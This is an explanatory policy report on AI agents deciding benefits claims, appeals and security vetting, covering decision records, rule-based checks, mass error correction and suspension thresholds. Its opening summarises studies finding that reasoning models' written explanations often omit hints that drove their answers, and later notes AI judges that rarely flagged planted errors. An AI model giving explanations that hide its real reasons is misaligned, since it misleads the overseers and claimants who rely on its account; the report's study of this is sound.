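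*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily accurate.

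In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models on ordinary questions without hints. They asked whether one thing was larger or later than another, then separately asked the reverse. Answering yes to both is contradictory, but some models argued plausibly for both answers. This happened systematically in 13% of question pairs with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

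Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on one test and very well on the other, so an agency can't look up a single rate of "faithfulness". The models tested are also well behind current ones. The agency therefore has to measure its own agent on its own cases.

Testers can check whether a notice gives the real reasons for a decision by changing one thing in the file and running the case again. Suppose an employer's form calls each of 200 claimants "unreliable," a remark with no legal relevance, and the agent denies all 200 claims. Testers delete the remark, and 30 of the denials become approvals. If nine of the 30 original denial notices mentioned the remark, the agent disclosed a decisive factor in 30% of those cases. Testers should also rerun the unchanged files, because some results will change by chance.

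Officials can also give reasons that differ from their real motives, and courts rarely investigate what an official was thinking. US courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so the agency usually cannot defend it later with a better reason. It is still fair to expect more of an AI agent, because a claimant can question an official at a hearing, whereas questioning an AI agent only produces more text of uncertain accuracy. An AI agent may also apply the same hidden factor to thousands of claims. The agency can detect that factor by changing details in the files and having the AI agent decide them again, which it cannot do with an official.

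Some software estimates which inputs influenced a model's result after the model has produced it. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that a person who challenges such an estimate is challenging an approximation made by a different system. The estimates can also vary greatly between nearly identical cases. They may help testers look for problems, but they are a weak basis for a letter that tells someone why they lost their income.

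### What belongs in the decision record

An agency can avoid asking the model to explain itself if it writes the reasons from a decision record. The agent saves each step as it works, and the notice may include only facts and findings that appear in the record. For each case, the agency should keep:

- every document the agent received, with the date, and the passage it relied on for each fact
- every database it searched and every question it asked, including searches that found nothing and questions nobody answered
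- evidence that conflicted with its findings, and how the agent or an official resolved the conflict
- the legal conditions it checked, the result for each one, and the version of the rules
- the version of the model, its instructions and its settings
- the agent's recommendation, what the official opened, and any changes the official made
- the notice as the person received it, and evidence of delivery.

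The failed searches may be the most important part of the record. In the warehouse worker's case, the letter might say there was "no evidence" that the worker was enrolled in a course, but the record would show that the agent never asked the college.

Lawfare recommends that an agency not only store its records but also be able to reproduce a decision when it is challenged, with the same inputs giving the same output. Rule-based software can do this easily if the agency keeps the old version. A language model may give a different answer on the second run, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version that handled the claim. The agency should therefore save what the agent produced, and its contract should require the supplier to keep old versions available while people can still appeal. If the agency can reclaim benefits for six years, as Michigan's unemployment agency could, it needs to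 keep the record for at least that long.

A complete record shows that the agent read the resignation letter and then concluded that the worker had no good reason to leave, but not which sentence in the letter caused that conclusion. Full records also contain private information about employers, relatives and other claimants, so the agency may have to remove some details before releasing them. Few people will read a hundred pages of logs, so the notice should summarize the record, which should be available to anyone who wants to check it.

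### Letting fixed rules decide

A more ambitious solution is to use the language model only to extract facts from the documents, such as the last day of work and the wages in each quarter. Ordinary software then makes the decision by applying the legal conditions to those facts. If the worker needed $3,200 in wages and the agent found $2,900, the software can give that shortfall as the reason for the denial, and it will be the actual reason.

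The person still has to be able to check the facts. If the agent missed a $400 paycheck, the software's answer will be wrong, even though it is precise and consistent. But the worker can see the $2,900 figure and send in the missing pay stub.

The same kind of logic can check a notice before the agency sends it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, did this for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. Their system, which does not itself decide eligibility, uses a language model to translate the CalFresh regulations and the reason in a notice into logical statements. A program called a solver then tests whether the reason, the facts and the outcome are consistent with the law. If they conflict, it lists the regulations involved.

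They tested the system on 50 appeal cases. To create faulty examples, they reversed each outcome and left the reason unchanged, so that a notice might approve benefits because the person's income was too high. The system classified about 98% of the examples correctly. It was worse at identifying the right regulation, with scores from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases, where 1 is perfect.

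The error in a notice that approves someone for earning too much is easy to catch, but agencies rarely send such notices. More often, their notices leave out a fact or rely on a wrong one, and the check can miss these problems. In one test case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded "the gross income limit for a household of one." The solver found this reason consistent with the law. But the quoted sentence gives neither his income nor the limit, and two different limits appeared in his case, $1,354 and $2,082 a month. He complained that somebody had told him his unemployment benefits would not count. The sentence also omits that the county had counted $1,950 of them. His total income was above both limits, so the decision may well have been right, but he could not have checked it from that reason.

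Leonelli proposes a different arrangement, called Glassbox, for cases with uncertain facts. A language model extracts the facts, and a Bayesian network calculates the result. A Bayesian network is a diagram of facts that affect one another, with a probability attached to each link. If the extracted facts are inconsistent, the network triggers another check by the model. In an invented benefits case, the model identifies an applicant as unemployed but possibly receiving regular income. The network triggers a recheck of the bank statements and other income evidence, then calculates an 87% probability that the applicant is eligible.

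Glassbox is a concept without a working system. In the example, the network gives four facts separate probabilities: 91% that the applicant is unemployed, 83% that they have no income, 97% that they are a resident and 88% that they have paid enough contributions. If the law required all four, the probability of eligibility could not exceed the lowest, 83%. The network's result of 87% means either that it does not treat every condition as essential or that the figures are inconsistent. A claimant's lawyer could find this problem in a minute, and could not do the same with a language model's unstructured judgment. A busy official, however, might simply trust the precise number. Leonelli acknowledges that a badly designed network can produce coherent but wrong reasoning, which may carry more authority because it looks orderly.

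It is also unclear what a benefits office should do with an 87% probability that someone paid contributions for long enough. The legal condition is either met or not, so an office that is only that sure should usually look for the missing record. Fixed rules suit such conditions better, and probabilities are more useful for deciding what to investigate next.

### Saying what would change the result

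A notice can also tell the person what would have led to a different decision, as the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A statement such as "You would qualify if your monthly income were $60 lower" is short, and people can understand it without knowing how the software works. It shows them whether they are close to qualifying and which fact is worth disputing.

The agency must calculate this statement rather than rely on a guess generated by the model. If the software applies fixed rules, the agency can change the income and run it again. With an agent, the agency has to rerun the whole case, because a changed fact can lead the agent to ask different questions. It also has to do this several times, because the result can vary by chance.

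Statements about what change would have altered a decision can still mislead. If a claim fails on both income and residency, a lower income would change nothing unless the person also proved residency. The agency therefore has to check every condition before it promises that one change would be enough. Where several different changes would each be enough, a supplier could choose one that diverts attention from an embarrassing factor. Some changes are also useless as advice, such as being ten years older, or harmful, as when a parent turns down a shift because a letter implied that they should earn less.

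Most importantly, the statement depends on the agency's facts being correct. If someone's income is already $60 lower than the agency's figure, they need to know where the wrong figure came from.

### Reasons for judgment calls

All of these methods work best when the law sets a clear test, and are much weaker when someone has to decide whether a worker had good cause to quit, whether care is medically necessary or whether a family deserves a hardship grant. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla accept that logical rules cannot fully capture such standards.

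Fixed rules may hide the judgment. The software might require the agent to enter "good cause: yes or no" and then apply a rule that people without good cause do not qualify. The trace would look objective, although the agent had decided the only difficult question before the rules ran. A statement of what would change the result would also be imprecise, because there is no exact amount of hardship at which the answer becomes yes. The record can show what evidence the agent and the official considered, but not how they should have weighed it.

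For these decisions, an official should write the central reason. The agency should first publish the factors that count, as the court required Idaho to do for "health and safety." The official can then explain which factors supported the person, which did not, and why those against the person mattered more. An agent can find the evidence and check that the draft addresses every point the person raised, but if it also writes the explanation of how the factors were weighed, the official may only be approving a fluent argument.

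The published factors must not limit the evidence a person can present. In Lawfare's example, if the law uses a standard of medical necessity, a person must be able to present relevant evidence that the automated process did not consider. The notice should therefore invite other evidence as well as corrections to the facts it lists.

This takes time, and an office with thousands of hardship requests may object that it doesn't have enough. But a useful reason may need only three or four sentences. If an official who has read the file cannot write them, the agency probably does not yet have a good enough reason to refuse.

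### The same denial, written twice

Suppose the state refuses the warehouse worker who quit to take a course. A poor notice might read:

> We have denied your claim for unemployment benefits. After careful review of all available information, we found that you left your job without good cause. You may appeal within 10 days.

A better one might read:

> We have denied your claim for unemployment benefits from March 2. You told us that you quit Hartwell Storage to take a 12-week certificate course at Lakeside College. State law lets us pay people who quit for training if the training is approved. We could not find your course on the state's list of approved training dated January 5. This is our only reason for denying your claim. You earned enough to qualify, and we did not count your employer's silence against you. We did not contact the college. If the state has approved your course, perhaps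 under another name, you can send us a letter from the college and we will look again. You can also send anything else you think shows you had good cause to leave. An AI system collected the documents and drafted this letter. Dana Ruiz, a claims adjudicator, read your statement, checked the list and made the decision. You can call Dana Ruiz at the number above to discuss it or to get your file, including every search the system made. You can appeal by April 6 online, by mail or by phone. You do not need new evidence to appeal.

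The first notice gives the worker enough information to file an appeal, but not enough to prepare one. The worker might spend the 10 days collecting proof of low wages or a difficult supervisor, when the state's only concern was the status of the course. The phrase "all available information" also hides that nobody called the college.

With the second notice, the worker can ask the college for a letter that afternoon. If the course isn't approved, the worker can argue that the list is out of date or that the law recognizes other good reasons to leave, or can decide that an appeal is not worth the effort. A legal aid lawyer can see the disputed point at once. The notice also contains statements that can be disproved using the decision record. If the record shows that Dana Ruiz approved the denial after nine seconds and never opened the list, the worker can show that the official did not review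 the case as described in the notice.

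## Running appeals and correcting errors across all cases

A clear notice helps the warehouse worker only if the worker appeals, and most people who receive a wrong decision probably do not. An agency therefore needs an appeals process that people can use and a way to find the wrong decisions that nobody challenged.

### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose an AI agent wrongly denies 1,000 claims. If 5% of the claimants appeal and 60% of their appeals succeed, the agency corrects 30 denials and leaves 970 uncorrected. In general, the number of uncorrected wrong denials is *w*(1 − *as*), where *w* is the number of wrong denials, *a* is the share of wrongly denied claimants who appeal and *s* is the share of their appeals that succeed.

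Better tribunals would change little, because even if all 50 appeals succeeded, 950 of the 1,000 wrong denials would remain. At a 60% success rate, 83% of the people wrongly denied would have to appeal for half of the errors to be corrected.

Michigan's experience was close to this example. Appeals had resolved only about 7% of the MiDAS fraud cases, and the agency later reversed 70% of the rest.

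Germans who disagree with a decision by a jobcenter, the office that pays basic income support, must usually file an objection with it before they can sue. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that they filed about half a million objections in 2025. Between a quarter and a third of completed objections led to a full or partial correction, as did about a third of lawsuits. An error or omission by the office was the deciding factor in 51% of the successful objections.

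Court statistics can understate what a challenge achieves. Claimants won 21% of the cases that Saxony's social courts decided in 2025, but many more cases ended without a ruling. According to Medienservice Sachsen, the authorities conceded 1,403 of those, the parties settled 576 and claimants withdrew 5,643. Some who withdrew probably had weak cases, and others may have been too worn out to continue.

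None of these appeal success rates measures the error rate across all decisions. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and the rates leave out people who don't appeal because they cannot understand the notice.

Some people never get a decision on whether they qualify. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge held that failures at Missouri's SNAP call center violated due process. The center was so congested that applicants could not complete their required interviews. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) reports that up to half of the state's denials were procedural, based on something like a missed interview rather than on income. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and many then dialed again, which made the queue longer.

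An auditor who read one of these files would find a missed interview and a denial that followed the rules. The agency has to compare its denials with its phone records to see the problem.

### Making an appeal usable

In *Challenging the Machine*, Susan Landau and three co-authors call for an appeals process that people can use regardless of their language, education or income. They point out that formal appeals can involve confusing paperwork and time away from work or caregiving, and that free legal services have very limited capacity.

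**Time limits.** A ten-day appeal limit can expire before the letter reaches someone who has moved. Federal SNAP rules give households 90 days to ask for a hearing. An agency should accept a late appeal if its own notice was wrong or too vague to answer. It also needs a deadline for deciding appeals. The social court in Duisburg took an average of 13.65 months to finish a case in 2025, down from 14.8 months the year before, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026).

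A SNAP household that asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect can usually keep its benefits until the decision, but it must repay them if it loses. Someone who receives $250 a month and waits three months risks a $750 debt, which could deter people with good cases from appealing. Where the law allows, the agency should waive repayment after an honest appeal. A first-time applicant has no payments to continue, so a fast hearing matters more.

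The official who hears the appeal should read the person's statement and the original documents, and form a provisional view, before opening the agent's recommendation. Landau and colleagues also want administrative law judges to be trained in how automated systems go wrong. A trained judge might ask which name the agent used when it searched for the worker's course.

If the agency uses AI to help with appeals, it should instruct the AI to point out mistakes. A ruling that avoids a mistake without mentioning it helps one claimant but gives the agency no reason to look for similar mistakes in other cases. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight language models acted as judges and received a lawyer's material with a planted error. They adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, although they may have remembered some of the cases rather than checked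 the record. But they named and corrected it only 9% of the time under ordinary instructions, and 25% of the time when the researchers told them they had a duty to do so.

Germany's legal aid scheme pays a lawyer €42 for advising someone and €102 for handling an objection, according to a statement by the welfare group Tacheles that Sell quotes. The number of specialist lawyers in this field has been falling for years. AI could provide some of the missing help. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo proposes that agencies offer an AI system that explains deadlines and what evidence would strengthen an appeal. This system should be separate from the agent that made the decision, and people should also be able to get advice from someone who does not work for the agency.

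The agency should send the record of what the agent searched and found as soon as someone appeals, so that they have time to use it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) groups lawsuits and other challenges to automated benefits systems by how much evidence the challengers could obtain. It records full access and a successful outcome in the Idaho and Arkansas cases, and no access and a failed challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system. This pattern suggests that access to evidence helps challenges succeed, but the categories are debatable. The paper counts the case against SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, as one of full access, although the government never disclosed the risk model. There is also a counterexample in California, which reversed mass lockouts in an unemployment fraud dispute even though the challengers had no access.

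### One correction for everyone, or one error

When an official misunderstands a rule, a successful appeal corrects one decision and may not change how that official handles the next case. Caputo argues that a central AI system would be easier to correct, because a court order to improve an algorithm "propagates across every case the system handles."

Being able to correct errors across all cases at once is a real advantage, but mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose 100 adjudicators each decide 100 claims a month, and one of them misreads the rule on approved training and wrongly refuses five people. If an agent handles all 10,000 claims with the same misreading, it wrongly refuses about 500 people a month. If the agency takes six months to notice, it has about 3,000 people to find. Caputo lists error propagation among the risks of AI adjudication and relies on audits and monitoring to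 control it.

An agent's consistency can make its mistakes harder to notice. If one of 100 adjudicators refuses far more training claims than the others, a manager can see the difference in a simple table. If one agent decides every claim, the manager has nothing to compare it with, so the agency needs officials to decide a sample of the same claims independently.

An order to fix the software can also be hard to carry out. A programmer can predict the effect of correcting a fixed rule, but changing an agent's instructions can have unexpected effects. For example, instructing an agent to search more widely for training courses might also make it accept courses that the state has not approved. After any correction, the agency should rerun all its test cases, including those unrelated to the ruling.

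The order's biggest limit is that it may help only future claimants. People the agent has already refused get nothing unless somebody reopens their cases.

### Finding the people who did not appeal

US law already recognizes a duty of this kind in SNAP. If a state discovers that its own error deprived a household of benefits, federal rules require it to restore them without waiting for the household to ask. But the restoration generally covers only the 12 months before the discovery, so a state that takes three years to notice a mistake may owe the household only one year of benefits.

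The rule leaves open how hard the state has to look. An agency should search for similar errors when:

- an appeal succeeds because of something the agent did, rather than because of new evidence
- a court or tribunal rejects the agent's method or reading of the law
- a random check finds the same mistake more than once
- challenges to one type of decision rise sharply
- a new version of the model gives different answers on the standard test cases.

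Correcting errors across all cases requires everyone who reverses a decision to record why. The German figures show that offices can separate their own mistakes from other reasons for a correction. When an agent made the decision, a simple code such as "income error" is not enough, because it could mean a misread pay stub, a faulty database or the wrong rule. The reviewer should identify the step that failed.

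Suppose the warehouse worker appeals, and the official finds the course on the state's approved list under a slightly different name. The agent had searched only for the exact title. The decision records show that it began doing this on February 9, when the supplier replaced the model, and that it has since issued 1,400 denials giving the reason that a course was not on the list.

The agency could then take these steps:

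1. Stop the agent from issuing more denials on this ground.
2. Select all 1,400 cases by model version, rule and reason for denial.
3. Check a random sample of earlier denials, in case the previous version made the same mistake less often.
4. Search for people who gave up after the agent told them that their course did not qualify, since they may never have received a formal denial.
5. Have officials compare each course with the list, using the documents already in the file.
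6. Pay those who qualify, and write to everyone else whose case changed.

At five minutes each, the 1,400 checks would take about 117 hours. The agency can run the corrected agent on the old files to decide which ones officials read first, but it should not simply accept the agent's answers, because the correction may have introduced a new error.

The agency should make every correction it can without requiring people to apply. If it writes to 1,400 people and asks them to request a review, many of those who did not appeal the first time will not respond. Some will have moved, as Michigan found when it was still looking for people to refund in 2019, so the agency should also try phone numbers, current employers' records and other benefit offices.

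When a court finds that an AI system acted unlawfully, it can set the system's decisions aside, or return the matter to the agency and leave the decisions in force for now. Caputo warns that setting aside every decision could leave millions of people waiting while the agency starts again, including many whom the fault never affected. But Caputo accepts that a court may have to set the decisions aside if the system systematically refused eligible people. A court can often avoid the worst of this disruption by setting aside only the denials that the fault could have affected, so that people who were correctly paid keep their benefits.

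### Who pays for the corrections

If 420 of the 1,400 people had an approved course and each lost $240 a week for 10 weeks, the agency would owe them about $1 million. The fund that pays benefits should cover this, because it would have paid them that money without the error. The agency should pay for the search and any compensation for evictions or bank charges from its own budget, because otherwise it has little reason to test the next model properly.

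The supplier should bear some of the cost if it changed the model without warning or broke its contract. But the agency should pay claimants without waiting to settle any dispute with the supplier, and recover what it can afterward.

A search may also reveal people whom the agent wrongly approved. Where the law allows, the agency should let them keep the money if they gave accurate information. They have probably spent it, and sending out many debt notices because of the agency's own mistakes would discourage people from coming forward.

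### When to suspend the agent

Landau and colleagues recommend that every system have an "off-ramp," a way to stop using automation if people cannot effectively challenge its decisions. They acknowledge that this is hard once an agency has spent a lot on development. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), which examines how organizations abandon algorithms, found that many owners first tried to repair the system. Relatively few of those who chose to abandon one publicly explained why.

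Repairing the agent is sensible when the fault is small, but it should not keep refusing people while engineers work on it. An agency can suspend the agent's adverse decisions and let it continue to collect documents or approve clear cases. It should do so immediately if the agent is applying an unlawful rule, if the supplier has changed the model without testing the change, or if missing records make it impossible to reconstruct decisions.

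For less obvious problems, the agency needs to set a numerical limit before launch. Suppose it tolerates errors in 3% of the agent's refusals, and officials recheck a random 200 refusals each week. At that rate, they would expect to find about six errors. If the agency suspends the agent at 12 or more, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the true error rate rose to 10%, the check would detect it in the first week about 98% of the time. A lower limit would catch smaller problems but cause more false alarms.

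Landau and colleagues also suggest watching the number and type of challenges, because a high rate may point to flaws. This is a useful extra signal, but a low rate doesn't show that a system is sound, since few people appealed against MiDAS despite its errors.

An agency can suspend an agent only if officials can take over its work. An agency that has laid off its adjudicators may have to choose between using a faulty agent and making no decisions. Agencies should therefore keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims and practice the changeover.

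### Quality assurance or individual hearings

If appeals reach so few mistakes, an agency might do more good by spending the money on checking its work. Jerry Mashaw made this case after studying how the Social Security Administration decides disability claims. As Daw and colleagues describe it, Mashaw argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors, and that fairness, accuracy and speed depend on how well the whole system performs. Mashaw called this "the management side of due process."

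Suppose the 1,000 wrong denials in the earlier example were among 10,000 denials. Careful reviewers who checked a random 300 would find about 30 errors, the same number that appeals corrected. But the agency could also estimate from the sample that between 7% and 14% of all denials were probably wrong, and the sample would include people who never thought of appealing. If several of the 30 errors had the same cause, the agency could look for everyone else affected by it.

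AI may make such checks cheaper. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a process in which AI flags possible errors and a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag. The simulation assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors would be corrected. These percentages were not measured in a working office, but an agency could test them.

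Quality assurance can correct only the errors someone decides to measure. As Daw and colleagues note, SNAP's payment reviews miss eligible people who never managed to complete an application, so Missouri could have improved its payment error rate while its phone lines stayed jammed.

Another objection is moral: being right 97% of the time does not justify an agency's wrongly taking away a woman's rent money. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that accuracy alone does not make people accept an authority as rightful. They also want rules they recognize, reasons they can follow and a way to challenge the result. This argument is about what people accept, and they could accept an unfair process or reject a fair one. The woman's claim is stronger because the law entitles her to the money, whatever the public thinks of the system.

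Hearings also produce information that reviews of sampled files miss. A quality reviewer who reads the warehouse worker's file sees that the course was not on the list and may agree with the denial, but the worker can explain at a hearing that the college changed the course's name. An agency that replaced hearings with file reviews would keep missing any information its agent had failed to collect.

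Mashaw also criticized the *Mathews* test for undervaluing dignity, so one can support better management without opposing hearings. Abiri calls for remedies that fix both outcomes and rules, and hearings and quality assurance should work together to do this. The hearing corrects the decision and identifies the fault, and quality assurance finds the other people the fault affected.

However, a good audit should not count against an individual. Caputo proposes that courts presume that the technical side of an agency's decision is reasonable if the agency has properly audited its AI, while allowing challengers to prove specific flaws. That presumption may suit a challenge to the whole system, but it would be unfair to apply it to whether this worker's course was on the list, because an agent that is right in 97 of 100 cases can still be wrong in this one.

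### When AI makes it easier to appeal

All of this assumes that few people appeal, and AI may be changing that. Schmitz and colleagues define "agentic flooding" as AI agents straining a public service by sharply increasing the number or complexity of requests it receives. They screened 2,288 services and found 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions, including the 55% rise at some German social courts. In 87% of the cases, people appeared to be using AI to write text and handling the rest themselves. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, but the study cannot establish that AI caused the increases, and some began before ChatGPT existed.

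The 55% figure is much higher than the general increase in Germany. New lawsuits in the social courts of North Rhine-Westphalia rose 9% in 2025 to 66,308, still far below the 89,384 in 2018, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026) reports a rise of almost 20% in Hesse. A national survey found increases of 10% in ordinary lawsuits and 47% in requests for urgent rulings, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026).

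The urgent cases are the more serious problem, because judges must put other work aside for them. The president of the Federal Social Court warned that the increase could block the courts (Rath, 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*). NRV (2026), an association of judges, adds that some AI-written filings contain irrelevant or invented material, which courts must still check carefully. Schmitz and colleagues mention letters of more than 4,000 pages. Some courts are coping so far, though. The president of the Duisburg court largely blamed AI for the jump in urgent cases there, yet the average case still became shorter.

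AI is one of several plausible causes of the rise in challenges to jobcenters. From January to July 2026, urgent cases against jobcenters rose by 125%, lawsuits by 19% and objections by 31%. The study that Sell discusses suggests growing financial pressure on people with low incomes as one explanation, and a campaign group blames harsher decisions by the jobcenters.

More appeals can also mean that more people get what they are legally entitled to. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 10,000 denials were wrong. If AI help raised the appeal rate from 5% to 20% for everyone, and the success rate among the wrongly denied stayed at 60%, appeals would correct 120 errors instead of 30. The tribunal would also have to hear 2,000 appeals instead of 500, and 1,800 of them would come from people the agency had correctly refused.

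One response is to charge people for filing. German social courts rarely cost claimants anything and do not require a lawyer. In November 2026, Saxony's justice minister was considering a fee for lawsuits after courts received complaints of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

A fee is quick to introduce and would probably reduce the number of cases. But it discourages people with little money rather than people with weak cases. Someone who has just lost their income may be unable to pay even €30, while someone with savings can pay it and submit 300 pages without merit. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers most harm poor and vulnerable people and may do little to prevent very long submissions. Many jurisdictions also prohibit fees for welfare applications. Requiring in-person appointments similarly discourages people who are disabled, live far away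 or cannot leave work.

Courts and agencies could use an appeal form that asks which decision the person disputes, which fact is wrong and what evidence supports the appeal. The form could set a short limit on the main statement and none on relevant documents. Staff could combine duplicate appeals from the same person, and a tribunal could decide one case first when hundreds involve the same alleged fault. NRV proposes easy digital access to the social courts, with help for the people who use it. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments identify their most exposed services in advance and add digital identity checks, which would allow limits on repeat submissions. People who cannot use a digital identity would need another way to appeal.

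If appeals rise, the agency should check how many succeed before it tries to discourage them. A steady success rate would suggest that people are now challenging mistakes they used to accept, while a sharp fall would suggest more weak appeals. In Saxony, the share of court rulings that favored claimants fell from 26% in 2022 to 23% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, a modest decline that began before the surge.

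If governments want a financial deterrent, they could charge the agency for every appeal it loses because of its own mistake. Under this rule, the jobcenters would have paid for about half of the objections that succeeded in 2025, and claimants would have paid nothing.

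## Vetting people for clearances, watchlists and visas

An appeal or an audit can correct a benefits decision because someone can usually establish what a person earned or why they left a job. Vetting decisions are harder to correct this way because officials are predicting whether someone will leak a secret or attack an airplane, and they may keep the evidence classified. The United States makes such predictions about people who need security clearances, board flights or hold visas, and has begun to use AI for some of this work.

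### How an official decides on a clearance

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. It also makes 85% of clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Overbaugh (2026), then DCSA's acting director, told Congress in *An Update on DOD’s Struggling Background Check System* that the agency conducted 426,400 Secret-level and 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations in fiscal 2025.

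Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process* that a government agency must sponsor anyone applying for a clearance. The applicant then fills in a detailed questionnaire. The agency runs database checks and may grant an interim clearance while an investigator gathers records and interviews the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator, a trained official who did not conduct the investigation, then makes the decision.

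Adjudicators apply 13 published guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, finances, drug use and criminal conduct. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) sets them out for applicants. Few facts automatically disqualify an applicant. Under the "whole person" approach, the adjudicator considers how serious and recent the conduct was, why it happened and whether the person has changed. A $30,000 hospital debt that an applicant is paying off may therefore matter less than a $5,000 gambling debt that the applicant hid. Two agencies can also reach different decisions on the same file, because one may accept a risk that the other will not.

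Someone refused a security clearance has more ways to respond than most people whose trustworthiness is judged. Under a 1995 executive order, the agency must give its reasons in writing, in as much detail as national security permits. The applicant can request the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer, reply and appeal to a panel. DCSA's *Adjudications* says that appeals go to a board in the relevant military service or to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. Contractors' employees can have a hearing before an administrative judge at that office. If an employer still needs the person a year after a final refusal, it can ask DCSA to reconsider.

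Delay can end a case before the agency makes a decision. If an employer withdraws its job offer because the investigation is taking too long, the applicant has no refusal to appeal.

### From periodic checks to constant alerts

Officials used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years. Continuous vetting replaces this with automated checks of records on terrorism, crime, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, credit and other matters. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting across the government, reports that 78% of the workforce it wants to cover is enrolled.

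The new system improves security because officials can learn of an arrest within days instead of years. But an alert shows only that a database contains a record that seems to belong to the person. According to Biometric Update's *DHS’s personnel vetting clearance process still plagued by problems*, DCSA first checks whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing, and its investigators and adjudicators then gather the facts.

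The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). The department rated 92% of them low-risk (about 460,000), 6% medium-risk and 2% high-risk (about 10,000). With this many alerts, the initial sorting largely determines which people an investigator looks at.

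An unresolved alert can hurt someone even if officials never decide against them. LaToya Coleman of the defense contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee that such alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new positions or programs. Nobody had found these employees untrustworthy, so they had no decision to contest. The problem may be growing. DCSA's inventory of alerts that need further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

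The agency's own records can be wrong too. After a software release in January 2026, one of its systems incorrectly showed people as no longer enrolled in continuous vetting, according to DCSA's *Industry DISS Automated Provisioning Initiative*. The agency corrected the entries. It would help if DCSA set a deadline for resolving each alert and told the person about the alert, unless telling them would damage an investigation.

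### What DCSA says about its AI

Software already makes some favorable decisions alone. The eVetting service uses fixed rules to adjudicate cases with no issues or only low-risk issues, according to the Performance Accountability Council's report for the previous quarter, and 39 agencies now use it. Overbaugh also described automated rules that will let eligible people start work with an interim Secret clearance. Cases that do not qualify appear to go to an official, as in Wisconsin's approve-only model for unemployment claims.

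In its strategic plan, the agency nevertheless promises that "people will own every trust decision" (DCSA, 2026). This is true of eVetting only in that officials approved the rules. DCSA also plans to have at least 10 AI pilots in regular use across the agency by the end of March 2027.

In June 2026, Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at DCSA, told a conference that AI could cut parts of vetting from "months to hours." The agency wanted AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then give a senior analyst a package of evidence to judge, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. Nehmer did not name the AI systems. The agency vets companies as well as people.

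In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Pentagon was preparing AI tools that analyze text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness. DCSA then told Sternstein that its work on modernizing the polygraph (lie detector) involved no generative AI, large language models, or analysis of voices or facial expressions. It did not address other models, described in presentation slides, that researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" patterns in language.

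Such a tool would build on unreliable screening methods. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, calculated that a polygraph test that caught eight of ten spies in a group of 10,000 employees could also wrongly flag about 1,600 innocent people.

AI vetting is also spreading to people who will never hold a clearance. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) describes plans to use AI to check Pentagon-funded researchers. Experts warned that AI could misunderstand research partnerships and miss real espionage unless humans made the final decision. The Transportation Department uses AI to look for research grant applicants' links to foreign adversaries, according to *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants for links* (Graham, 2026). Because applicants are not usually entitled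 to a research grant, a rejected professor may have even less opportunity to respond than someone who loses a clearance.

### How small decisions can settle a case

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent attributes a man's $18,000 loan default to an engineer with the same name and birth date. It classes the debt as recent, rates the case medium-risk, and leaves out a letter from the bank because the letter gives a different address and seems to concern somebody else. The analyst then receives a consistent file of genuine documents about an engineer with a serious unpaid debt, without the letter that would have exposed the mistake.

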